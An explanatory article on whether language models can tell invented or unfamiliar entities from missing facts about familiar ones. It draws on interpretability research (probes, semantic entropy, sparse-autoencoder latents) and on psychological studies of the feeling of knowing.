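# Whether Language Models Can Tell Unfamiliar Concepts from Unknown Facts about Familiar Ones

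## The two kinds of not knowing and how they are tested

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It answers a question by repeating that prediction, and nothing in the procedure stops it from producing an answer that its training text never supplied. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Two different gaps can lead to one. The person, thing or term in the question may appear rarely or never in the training text, which makes it an unfamiliar concept. Or the person may appear in thousands of documents, but the model still lacks the detail that a user wants, which is a missing fact. When researchers write that a model "knows" something, they usually mean only that training left the information in its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and that some prompt can bring it out.

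Four questions show the difference.

| Question | What the model lacks | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| In which city was Barack Obama born? | Nothing | "Honolulu" |
| What was the name of Barack Obama's first dentist? | One fact about a familiar person | Admit that one gap |
| In which city was Brenda Johnston born? | Almost everything about an obscure real person | Look her up, or ask which Brenda Johnston |
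| In which city was the basketball player Wilson Brown born? | Nothing that anyone could supply, because researchers invented him | Question whether there is such a player |

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Brenda Johnston as an example of a subject about whom a model has stored nothing useful, so the model may complete the sentence about her birthplace with "Portland". Wilson Brown is a non-existent player from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The dentist example is a guess at a fact missing from the training text, since only a search of that text could confirm that no document names the dentist.

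"I don't know" would be an honest reply to every question in the table except the first, but it would help the user more with some than with others. For Wilson Brown, it leaves uncorrected the user's false belief that such a person exists. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a benchmark of more than 60,000 non-existent concepts, has a separate category of abstention for replies that decline to give the date or place but still presume that the thing exists. Other models respond to an invented name by expressing uncertainty, or by assuming a typing error and describing something similar. For Brenda Johnston, a model could make the opposite mistake and falsely deny that she exists.

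The two kinds of not knowing also need different remedies. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chat systems with web search often abstain correctly on invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. Searching helps less with rare terms, which return a few matches, and not at all where privacy or security rules it out. A search for Obama's dentist would return many pages about Obama, and the model would still have to detect that none of them answers the question.

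### Familiarity, existence and knowledge of a fact

A name can be familiar without belonging to anything real. Sherlock Holmes appears in far more training text than most real people, so a detector of familiarity should group him with Barack Obama, while a detector of existence should group him with Wilson Brown.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B "real or fictional?" about a list of names and compared the probabilities of the two words as the next word of the answer. Before the training that the paper mainly studies, the model gave well-known fictions such as Holmes and Hogwarts an average probability of 0.002 of being real, and invented names such as the Ondari River and the mineral orrenite 0.008. The real things matched to each group got 0.994 and 0.946, respectively. Familiarity alone can't produce this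 pattern, since Hogwarts is familiar and the model still classes it as fictional, as it does orrenite.

The low score for invented names is harder to interpret. With only two words to choose from, a model might label anything unfamiliar "fictional", and most of the real names in the test are well known (Toyota, the Irrawaddy River). The result therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to the name Brenda Johnston.

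There is also evidence that familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions affect models differently. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, placed 100 statements in a prompt as background and checked whether models still accepted true statements that they had accepted before. Some backgrounds came from fiction (the city of Bikini Bottom lies in the Pacific Ocean) and others used invented names (the city of Norminsk lies in Jamoates). Across 21 models, the backgrounds with invented names generally led models to stop accepting more of the true statements, often more than half.

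Knowing a particular fact about a person is different from finding the person familiar or knowing that they are real. Obama is both familiar and real, yet a model can still complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which appears near his name in many documents. Cheang and colleagues use this example to argue that a strong association with a person can produce a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

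### How a model recalls a fact

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector one update from attention, the only component that moves information between positions in the text, and another from the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The vectors produced along the way are the model's internal activity. After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields a probability for every possible next token. Researchers need the model's parameters to read its internal activity, so most of the experiments use open models, many of them with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

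The usual account of factual recall goes back to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". The account has three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the representation of the subject. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words most strongly encoded at the last token of the subject's name were words that Wikipedia associates with that subject. Most of this material came from the early MLPs.
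2. Attention carries information to the last position, first about the relation ("is owned by") and then about the subject. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.
3. Late layers extract the answer, using the relation to pick one attribute out of the enriched subject. Attention components did this in about 70% of the predictions.

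Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) later studied the first step in more detail in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looking for single neurons tied to single entities, using 200 popular entities. For 99% of the entities, the best candidate neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers. Suppressing that neuron selectively damaged recall about its own entity in 131 of the 200 cases. They also replaced the entity's name with a placeholder and activated the neuron there. On questions that the model could already answer, a right answer was among its top five next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The causal evidence was weaker in the other model families they tested.

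Both studies concern things that models do know, and Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that their models completed correctly. Still, the account suggests where each kind of ignorance should appear. With Wilson Brown, the first step has little information to work with. With Obama's dentist, the first step produces a rich representation of Obama as usual, and the failure comes only at extraction. If that is right, an unfamiliar name should leave an early, obvious trace, while a missing fact should leave a late, faint one or none at all. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), named after the human sense of knowing an answer before retrieving it, locates a model's yes-or-no judgment of whether it knows an answer about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work had located the stored facts around one-third of the way through.

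### The measuring instruments

To find out whether internal activity carries such a trace, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the vectors. They fit it on vectors for some names with known labels and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Probes and direct questions can also give quite different results. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained probes on true and false statements and then applied them to claims that various things exist. In an unmodified Qwen3-14B, the probes gave real entities a 76% probability of being real and made-up ones 45%, a gap of about 30 points. The same model's answers to the "real or fictional?" question separated the two groups by 87 points.

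The standard score for a probe or any other detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector of unfamiliar names gives two invented names scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three famous names scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one invented and one famous name, it orders all but one correctly (0.6 against 0.7), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

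A high AUROC does not show which difference between the groups a detector is using. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, came close to the matched design in the table above, using one question template to ask Polish models about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated athletes. He tried to match the names for length, but the number of tokens in a name alone still separated famous from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 for the smaller models.

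Other methods rely on confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model can rank right answers above wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but none of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right.

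Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. For probabilities *p*, it equals −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero if one token has all the probability and about 1.39 (with natural logarithms) if four tokens share it equally. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives an example of its limits. The small model Phi-2 completed a sentence about the height of Mount Cook, which is real, with an entropy of 2.14, and one about the fictional Mount Silverhorn with an entropy of 2.36. It recalled 3,724 metres for the first and made up roughly 2,800 for the second. This is a single pair of mountains, but it shows that entropy can be about the same whether a model recalls a fact or makes one up.

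Token entropy also mistakenly counts differences of wording as uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured the spread of meanings instead. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that imply each other ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and apply the entropy formula to the share of answers in each group. Five answers that all mean Honolulu give an entropy of 0, four for Honolulu and one for Chicago give 0.50, and five different cities give 1.61. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording.

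Semantic entropy fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Semantic entropy also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of ignorance. If a model gives five different cities for Wilson Brown and five different names for Obama's dentist, both sets of answers get the same score. A high score can therefore justify declining to answer, but it doesn't show which kind of ignorance caused it.

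### Deciding what a model already knows

All of these measurements need entities labelled as known or unknown to the model, and no way of labelling them is fully reliable. The easiest label to obtain is popularity, usually measured by visits to an entity's Wikipedia page. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.70, across 22 models, between page views and the probability that a model gives to an entity's name. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares page views with actual mentions in the training text of the OLMo models, which their developers publish. Across 2,000 entities the correlation was about 0.76, but among the rarest it was 0.10, and for rare people it was zero. Some of that drop comes from the study's design, because it sampled only the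 most and least mentioned entities of each type, and correlations shrink within any narrow range. Still, page views can distinguish a celebrity from an unknown person but are of little use for deciding which of two obscure people a model encountered in training.

A more direct method is to ask the model about each entity. Ferrando and colleagues label an entity "known" if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it gets them all wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses and failures of recall can put an entity in the wrong group. Failures of recall are the more serious problem for separating the two kinds of ignorance. A model may be familiar with a person but miss every question because the researchers happened to ask only hard ones. They would then label the person "unknown" and mistake missing facts for an unfamiliar concept.

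In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) label single facts instead. They collect six answers to each question and count the fact as known if all six are right and as lacking if none is. Fewer than 6% of the questions in each test fall in between. Yet when they reworded the prompt, sometimes only by adding an instruction to be accurate, models got between 4% and 14% of the "known" questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. To check the labels, the researchers used steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. On the trivia questions, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts but only 5–7% of those on facts the model seemed to lack. This suggests that the labels reflect a real difference in what models know, though the gap is modest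 and the models may have known a few of the "lacking" facts.

Invented names seem to be the cleanest test, since nobody can have learned about a thing that does not exist, but some may be real or easy to interpret. Jung and Gonen recombine pieces of real names, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and discard any result that appears in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. This check can miss real terms, including those coined after the corpus ends in 2023. Their list also includes "levamisole dermatitis", and anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug could make a sensible guess at what it means. Invented personal names may belong to real people, and there are surely real people called Wilson Brown. Brzezinka's obscure athletes help test whether a detector is only responding to the artificial look of invented names. If it also separates famous names from obscure real ones,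 that look can't be the whole explanation.

### Three views of what models register

Ferrando and colleagues, who use sparse autoencoders to break internal activity into learned directions, hold that models recognise entities they can recall facts about. Cheang and colleagues reply that this recognition signal reflects reliance on stored associations with a subject, so it detects wrong answers that lack such associations (unassociated hallucinations) but misses those that strong associations produce (associated hallucinations). A third view is that models detect that they lack the facts but answer anyway, as in Brzezinka's audit of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and fabricated athletes, which found two refusals and one hedge.

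## How people judge whether they know something

Most people asked about a country they have never heard of immediately say "I don't know". But when they try to name an actor they have seen in a dozen films, they may search their memory for several seconds and give up still convinced they know the name. Psychologists call this conviction the feeling of knowing. They usually measure it by asking people to predict whether they will later recognise the right answer among several options. These predictions are better than chance but far from perfect. Psychologists disagree about what produces the feeling. People may detect the answer in memory without being able to retrieve it, or they may infer that it is there from other signs, such as how familiar the question sounds or how much it brings to mind.

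### Fast and slow "don't know" answers

Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), in *Decisions About Ignorance*, proposed that people decide in two stages that they don't know something. They first search memory for anything relevant to the question, and if they find nothing, they quickly say "don't know". If they find something, they have to check whether it answers the question, so they take longer to say "don't know" when it doesn't.

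To test this, the researchers had people memorise simple facts, including some explicit statements of ignorance (for example, that it is unknown whether John has a chair). People took longer to say "don't know" to questions about these stated unknowns than to questions about which they had learned nothing, even though the statements supplied the answer. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended the work to stories in six experiments. Readers said "don't know" faster about facts that a story never mentioned, but only under certain conditions. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, both sets of results suggest that people use a lack of familiarity as a sign of ignorance. When researchers made unanswerable questions more familiar, people took longer to say "don't know" and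 more often wrongly claimed to know the answer.

The fast reply corresponds to an unfamiliar concept and the slow one to a missing fact about a familiar concept, but only roughly, because the speed depends on whether the person remembers anything relevant to the question. They may not, even when the question is about someone familiar. Someone who knows a great deal about Barack Obama may remember nothing about his teeth, and could give up on his dentist's name as fast as on Wilson Brown's birthplace.

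Giving up quickly also saves effort. Ackerman (2026) notes in *It's Time to Opt Out* that people who work through many questions spend the most time on the ones they are least likely to get right. Quitting the very hard ones early partly solves this problem.

### Direct access to the stored answer

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the procedure that most later studies follow. People try to recall an answer. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognise it, then take a recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, these judgments were fairly accurate. Hart concluded that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, which would spare them a search for something that isn't there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lets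 a user check whether a file exists without opening it, but rejects Hart's account.

People can make accurate predictions without such a monitor. A football fan who can't recall a goalkeeper's name could reasonably predict that she would recognise it, because she knows the names of many goalkeepers. The recognition test also adds noise. As Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) point out, people can choose the right option by eliminating the others, and the wrong options may be harder to eliminate for some questions than others.

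Yaniv and Meyer (1987) seemed to have better evidence for direct access. They gave people definitions of rare words. When people could not recall a word but felt strongly that they knew it, they were later better at telling that word from a meaningless string of letters. This suggested that the failed search had left the word partly active in memory. Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated the result, but they also found the same advantage when people did the letter-string task a week before seeing the definitions, which a failed search could not have caused. More likely, people know some topics better than others, which both strengthens their feeling of knowing and helps them recognize words from those topics.

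### The familiarity of the question

People may infer that they know an answer because the question is familiar. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this with arithmetic. They repeatedly showed people problems with two-digit numbers and gave them 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. A correct retrieval earned far more points, but people had only 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, compared with 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. People usually chose well. The researchers then switched the operator, so that someone who had practised 25 + 39 might see 25 × 39. People were just as likely to choose retrieval for these new problems as for the ones they had practised, even though they had never learned the answers.

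People may instead have mistaken the new problem for the old one and begun to recall the old answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, designed an experiment to rule this out. A quarter of the trials used special problems. On five of every seven presentations of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as people had chosen between retrieving and calculating, before they could answer. The problems therefore became more familiar without forming a strong link to any answer, right or wrong. Half the problems also used an invented operation, in which 52 # 34 means (5 + 3) × (2 + 4) × 3, keeping only the last two digits (here, 44), so nobody could have learned those answers before the experiment.

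The 20 people whose data the researchers analysed knew the answers to 9.6% of the special problems on average and 25.9% of the ordinary ones. Yet after the same total time on a problem, including time spent working on an answer, they chose retrieval about equally often for both. The number of times people had tried to solve a problem and the number of times they had only judged it both predicted whether they would choose retrieval. Schunn and colleagues suggest that solving a problem makes it more familiar because people process it more deeply. In a second experiment, familiarity still affected choices when people had seen the problems 24 hours earlier.

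Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested the effects of the question and the answer separately, using word pairs in which the first word was the cue and the second was the answer. Some people generated the answers while studying the pairs, and others only read them. Generating the answers improved recall but didn't affect the feeling of knowing. People had also seen half of the cue words in an earlier task, where they rated how pleasant the words were. Seeing the cues earlier strengthened the feeling of knowing but didn't affect recall. The results of a third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, were less clear because showing people the answers beforehand also strengthened the feeling. They ran a fourth experiment to correct problems with the third.

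Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993), in *The Cue-Familiarity Heuristic in Metacognition*, had people learn two lists of word pairs. When people failed to recall an answer from the second list, their feeling of knowing was stronger if its cue word had also appeared in the first list. Repeating the answer words had no such effect. In one experiment, however, people also produced more answers, both right and wrong, when the cues were more familiar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore caution that repeating a cue may make it more familiar, bring more material to mind, or both.

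### The amount that comes to mind

When people can't recall something, they usually still remember part of it, such as its first letter or rough meaning. In an experiment by Blake (1973), people who had memorised three-letter strings expected to recognise a string 32% of the time when they recalled none of its letters, and 73% of the time when they recalled two. Similarly, Schacter and Worling (1985) found in *Attribute Information and the Feeling-of-Knowing* that people who couldn't recall a word were better at saying whether it had a good or bad connotation if they felt that they knew it.

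Koriat objected that neither experiment explains how people could know which of their fragments are right. Both studies required people to answer even when they had to guess, so the researchers could count only correct fragments. The finding that people feel surer when more of their fragments are correct is as puzzling as the original finding that their predictions are accurate. He proposed that people can't detect whether a fragment is right and instead judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind and how easily.

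In his first experiment, 30 students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, one second per string. After 18 seconds of a distracting task, they reported as many letters as they wished. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then estimated their chance of recognising the string among eight options. The average estimate rose from 18% when they reported no letters to 40% when they reported two and 88% when they reported four.

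Wrong letters contributed to this rise. When Koriat compared cases with the same number of correct letters, more wrong letters went with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two occasions a student reported four wrong letters and was still very confident, with an average estimate of 90%. Both times, the student had reported the string from the previous trial.

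People's predictions succeed even though wrong letters can mislead them, because most of what comes to mind is right. In this experiment, 89% of the letters they reported were correct. The number of letters reported, right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well as people's own judgments did, with average rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.55 respectively (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

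Koriat's account implies that the feeling of knowing should mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) tested this with general-knowledge questions, which he sorted by how many people gave any answer and, separately, by how many of those answers were right. Among people who couldn't answer, questions that drew many answers from others produced a stronger feeling of knowing. On deceptive questions, which bring to mind more wrong answers than right ones, people with a stronger feeling of knowing were less likely to recognise the right answer. Earlier, Koriat and Lieblich (1977) had given 62 word definitions to 56 people and found that how well a definition elicited the right word was distinct from the initial feeling of knowing it produced.

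### Familiarity first, then retrieval

Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the two explanations after noticing how Israeli participants responded to two questions about American universities. When asked which state Yale is in, nobody answered correctly, but 42% gave wrong answers, naming nine states between them. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but only 8% did. When another group was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in, nobody offered an answer, and people correctly felt that they didn't know. Both groups could have named plenty of states, but only Yale was familiar. Its location was therefore a missing fact for these participants, while William and Mary was closer to an unfamiliar concept.

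The researchers proposed that people first make a quick judgment of whether they know the answer, based on how familiar the question is. If familiarity is low, they say "don't know" and stop. If it is high enough, they search memory, and whatever they find strengthens their feeling of knowing. The amount of material available in memory should therefore matter mainly for familiar subjects, and only after people have had time to search.

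To test this, they wrote sets of four questions. One set asked who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake*, a familiar ballet, and *The Legend of Joseph*, an unfamiliar one. Most people can think of many composers but few choreographers. In a preliminary study, people rated the familiar subjects 9.0 out of 10 for familiarity and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. In 40 seconds, they listed about seven members of the large categories, such as composers, and two of the small ones, such as choreographers.

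In the main experiment, 40 students tried to answer each question and then estimated their chance of choosing the right answer from four options. Their estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones, but they chose correctly only 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Category size also affected their estimates, and much more when the subject was familiar, as the researchers had predicted. The pattern was the same in eight sets of questions that nobody answered correctly, so access to the right answer is unlikely to explain it.

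Two further experiments put the theory to a harder test by varying the timing. Students decided whether to stake points on each question either as soon as they had read it or after ten seconds. The table shows how often they agreed to stake points.

| When students decided | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject | Large category | Small category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds | 69.5% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 40.4% |
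| Immediately (2.2 seconds on average) | 60.3% | 21.9% | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| Immediately, with extra pressure (1.7 seconds) | 67.8% | 35.2% | 55.4% | 47.6% |

Familiarity had a large effect at every speed. Category size also affected the immediate decisions, when people should hardly have begun to search, and it had some effect even for unfamiliar subjects. The researchers suggest that reading a question automatically brings some material to mind before any deliberate search. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. In the delayed decisions, category size mattered more for familiar subjects than for unfamiliar ones. This difference was not reliable in the immediate decisions, but it also did not vary significantly between the two conditions.

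Other work has found a different relationship between familiarity and retrieval. Schwartz and Smith (1997) taught people about imaginary animals and later asked for the animals' names. The more people had learned about an animal, the more often they felt that its name was on the tip of their tongue, but only when the cue was unfamiliar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot found nearly the opposite and could not explain the discrepancy. There is therefore much better evidence that familiarity and available material both affect the feeling of knowing than that they do so in any particular order.

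### Familiarity and recollection

Research on recognition makes a related distinction between familiarity and recollection. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, describes seeing a man on a bus and being certain of having met him before, without knowing where. He remembers only after searching his memory that the man is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial certainty is familiarity, and recovering the details of an earlier encounter is recollection. Yonelinas (2002), in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity*, reviewed 30 years of research and concluded that these are separate processes. Familiarity is generally available sooner, and distracting people while they study harms recollection more than familiarity.

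Other researchers dispute this, and the evidence on speed is mixed. Much of that evidence comes from asking people whether they "remember" encountering an item or only "know" it because it seems familiar. Strack and Förster (1995) found that making people more or less willing to say they recognised an item changed the number of "know" responses but not "remember" responses. *On Reporting Recollective Experiences and "Direct Access to Memory Systems"* (1997) reports a replication in which people could also say they were guessing. The manipulation then changed only the number of guesses. Some of the "know" responses in the earlier study were probably guesses that people had no other way to report.

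These experiments usually test whether people recognise an item from a list they studied, while research on the feeling of knowing concerns facts they may have learned years ago. In both lines of research, a name can seem familiar to someone who recalls nothing else about it.

### How fluency misleads

The feeling of familiarity may be an inference. Larry Jacoby and his colleagues argued that people process something more easily when they have met it before, and that they take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of past experience. This inference is usually right, but other causes of fluency can produce a false sense of familiarity.

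In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues (1989) had people read a list of invented names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, after telling them that none was famous. People then judged which names were famous on a second list, which mixed the old names with new invented names and the names of moderately famous people. Those tested a day later were more likely to call the old invented names famous than the new ones. Those tested immediately were less likely to, because they remembered the first list and knew that nobody on it was famous. Familiarity misled people only when they could no longer remember where it came from.

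A word can also seem familiar to people who have never seen it. Whittlesea and Williams (1998), in *Why Do Strangers Feel Familiar, but Friends Don't?*, found that people often mistakenly thought they had studied new, word-like inventions such as "hension". They made this mistake less often with new real words, even though they read real words faster. Whittlesea and Williams concluded that people don't expect to read a meaningless word so easily, so they attribute the surprising ease to having seen it before. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that, in later work by Whittlesea and Williams, such inventions seemed familiar on their own but new after a context, such as a rhyme, that led people to expect them to be easy to read.

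How easily people recall an answer can also mislead them about whether they will remember it later. In experiments by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), people expected to best remember the answers that came to mind fastest, but later recalled more of the answers that had taken them longer to find.

Psychologists also use invented items to measure how much people exaggerate their knowledge. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate their familiarity with 150 names and terms from various subjects. One in five was invented, such as "cholarine" and "plates of parallax", which appeared among real scientific terms. The researchers used the ratings to calculate two scores, one for how well people distinguished real items from invented ones and another for how readily they claimed to know items of either kind. Someone who claimed to know every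 item would score very high on the second but show no ability on the first. The first score rose with measured intelligence and the second with narcissism.

Over-claiming need not be dishonest. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance claimed more knowledge of invented financial terms, such as "pre-rated stocks". The relationship held when the researchers controlled for how much people actually knew, and when they warned people that some terms did not exist. In another experiment, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz rated their knowledge of geography more highly and claimed to know more invented places than people who had taken a hard quiz. This suggests that the feeling of knowing has a third source, the belief that one is the sort of person who would know.

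Later work has qualified both results. *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire Measure Overclaiming?* (Ludeke and Makransky, 2016) found that in a large community sample, people's scores didn't agree with other measures of exaggeration, so it is uncertain why people claim to know invented items. *Does Expertise Protect Against Overclaiming False Knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that people who know more about a subject claim to know modestly fewer of its invented terms, while people who merely feel expert claim to know more.

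### What each account predicts

The three main accounts of the feeling of knowing make different predictions. Researchers could test these predictions on any system that stores information and gives some sign of whether it knows an answer, such as a stated probability, a decision to answer or a measurement of its internal state.

If the cue-familiarity account is right, the sign should get stronger as the system encounters the question's terms more often, even if those encounters provide no information about the answer. Adding the answer to memory without making the question more familiar should not change it. The sign should also appear before the system starts to retrieve anything.

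The accessibility account predicts that the sign will be stronger when the question brings more material to mind, and brings it more easily, whether or not the material is right. The sign should develop during retrieval and weaken if something interrupts retrieval. It should be accurate only where most of the retrieved material is right, and it should point the wrong way on deceptive questions.

If the system has direct access to its memory, the sign should depend on whether the answer is there. Familiar wording and plausible wrong answers should make no difference. If the right answer is in memory, the sign should stay strong even when the system retrieves a wrong one.

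These accounts are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases, because all three predict a strong sign for a well-known fact about a celebrity and a weak one for an invented person about whom nothing comes to mind. The cases in this table can show which account is right.

| Case | Cue familiarity | Accessibility | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject, fact missing, many wrong answers come to mind | Strong | Strong | Weak |
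| Familiar subject, fact missing, nothing comes to mind | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Unfamiliar subject, fact missing, many wrong answers come to mind | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Unfamiliar subject, fact stored but out of reach, nothing comes to mind | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Only direct access would reliably distinguish a missing fact from a known one. A system that relied on familiarity alone would treat the name of Obama's dentist as known, like his birthplace, because Obama is familiar. One that relied on accessibility would make the same mistake whenever the question brought enough plausible names to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot's combined account also predicts this mistake. In the table's third case, however, it predicts only a weak sign of knowing, because an unfamiliar subject should stop the search before many wrong answers come to mind.

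## The view that models recognise the entities they know

Hart believed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory. Ferrando and colleagues propose a similar monitor for language models, but one that detects whether the model knows an entity rather than a single fact. They argue that once a model has processed the last token of "LeBron James", its internal activity reflects whether it can recall facts about him, and that this signal helps determine whether it answers or declines. They found the signal among directions that an algorithm had extracted from the model's activity without any labels for what the model knew, and they could change the model's answers by strengthening or removing it. Researchers at Anthropic later traced a similar mechanism in one of the company's commercial Claude models.

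### How a sparse autoencoder works

With a sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to detect. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each vector from one layer of the model by combining only a few of them. Researchers then look at which texts activate each direction and try to work out what it represents. They need such a tool because models seem to represent far more concepts than a vector has numbers, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

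For each vector **x**, the autoencoder takes three steps:

1. It multiplies **x** by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant, which gives one score for each latent. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used an autoencoder that computes 32,768 scores from a vector of 2,048 numbers.
2. It sets most of the scores to zero. In the autoencoders that Ferrando and colleagues used for Gemma 2, each latent has its own threshold. If the threshold is 3, a score of 2.5 becomes 0 and a score of 4.1 stays 4.1. Kazei's autoencoder keeps only 50 latents for each vector. The number that remains is the latent's activation, *a*, and a latent "fires" when its activation is above zero.
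3. It multiplies each activation by that latent's own fixed direction, **d**, and adds up the results and a constant: **x** ≈ **b** + Σ *a***d**.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between **x** and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for each latent that fires. The penalty leads many latents to each respond to one recognisable thing. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents for every vector, and few would mean anything on their own. The reconstruction is never perfect, so failing to find a latent for some property doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Kazei's autoencoder, for example, captured only about half of the variation in the vectors he studied.

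Because the last step expresses **x** as roughly a sum of directions, researchers can also steer the model by strengthening one latent. They add more of its direction **d**, replacing **x** with **x** + α**d**, where α sets how much is added.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They had models complete sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". As described earlier, they labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got none right. They then recorded which latents fired at the last token of each name.

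Each latent's separation score is the difference between how often it fires on known and unknown entities. A latent that fires on 170 of 200 known players and 10 of 200 unknown ones scores 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 as a detector of known players. To find latents that work for every type of entity, the researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types. A latent that scores 0.80 for players, 0.70 for films, 0.65 for cities and 0.30 for songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.50 for all four. The researchers also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

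In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The early layers had latents that worked for particular types of entity, and the more general ones appeared in the middle layers. This fits the account of recall in which early layers assemble what the model has stored about a subject. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) also supports this account. It reports that the model could reproduce a whole name from the middle-layer vector at the name's last token when the name was frequent in the training text, but not when it was less common.

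The best known-entity latent fired on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity latent fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered names keep most of the original words, so the latents can't be responding only to the topic. However, the odd spelling of "Joordan" could be a cue.

Songs released after August 2024, when the models' training data ended, provide a test that doesn't depend on the labels. The table shows how often each model's best latents fired on the titles of 283 such songs.

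| Latent | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector of unknown entities | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| Best detector of known entities | 13% | 22% | 6% |

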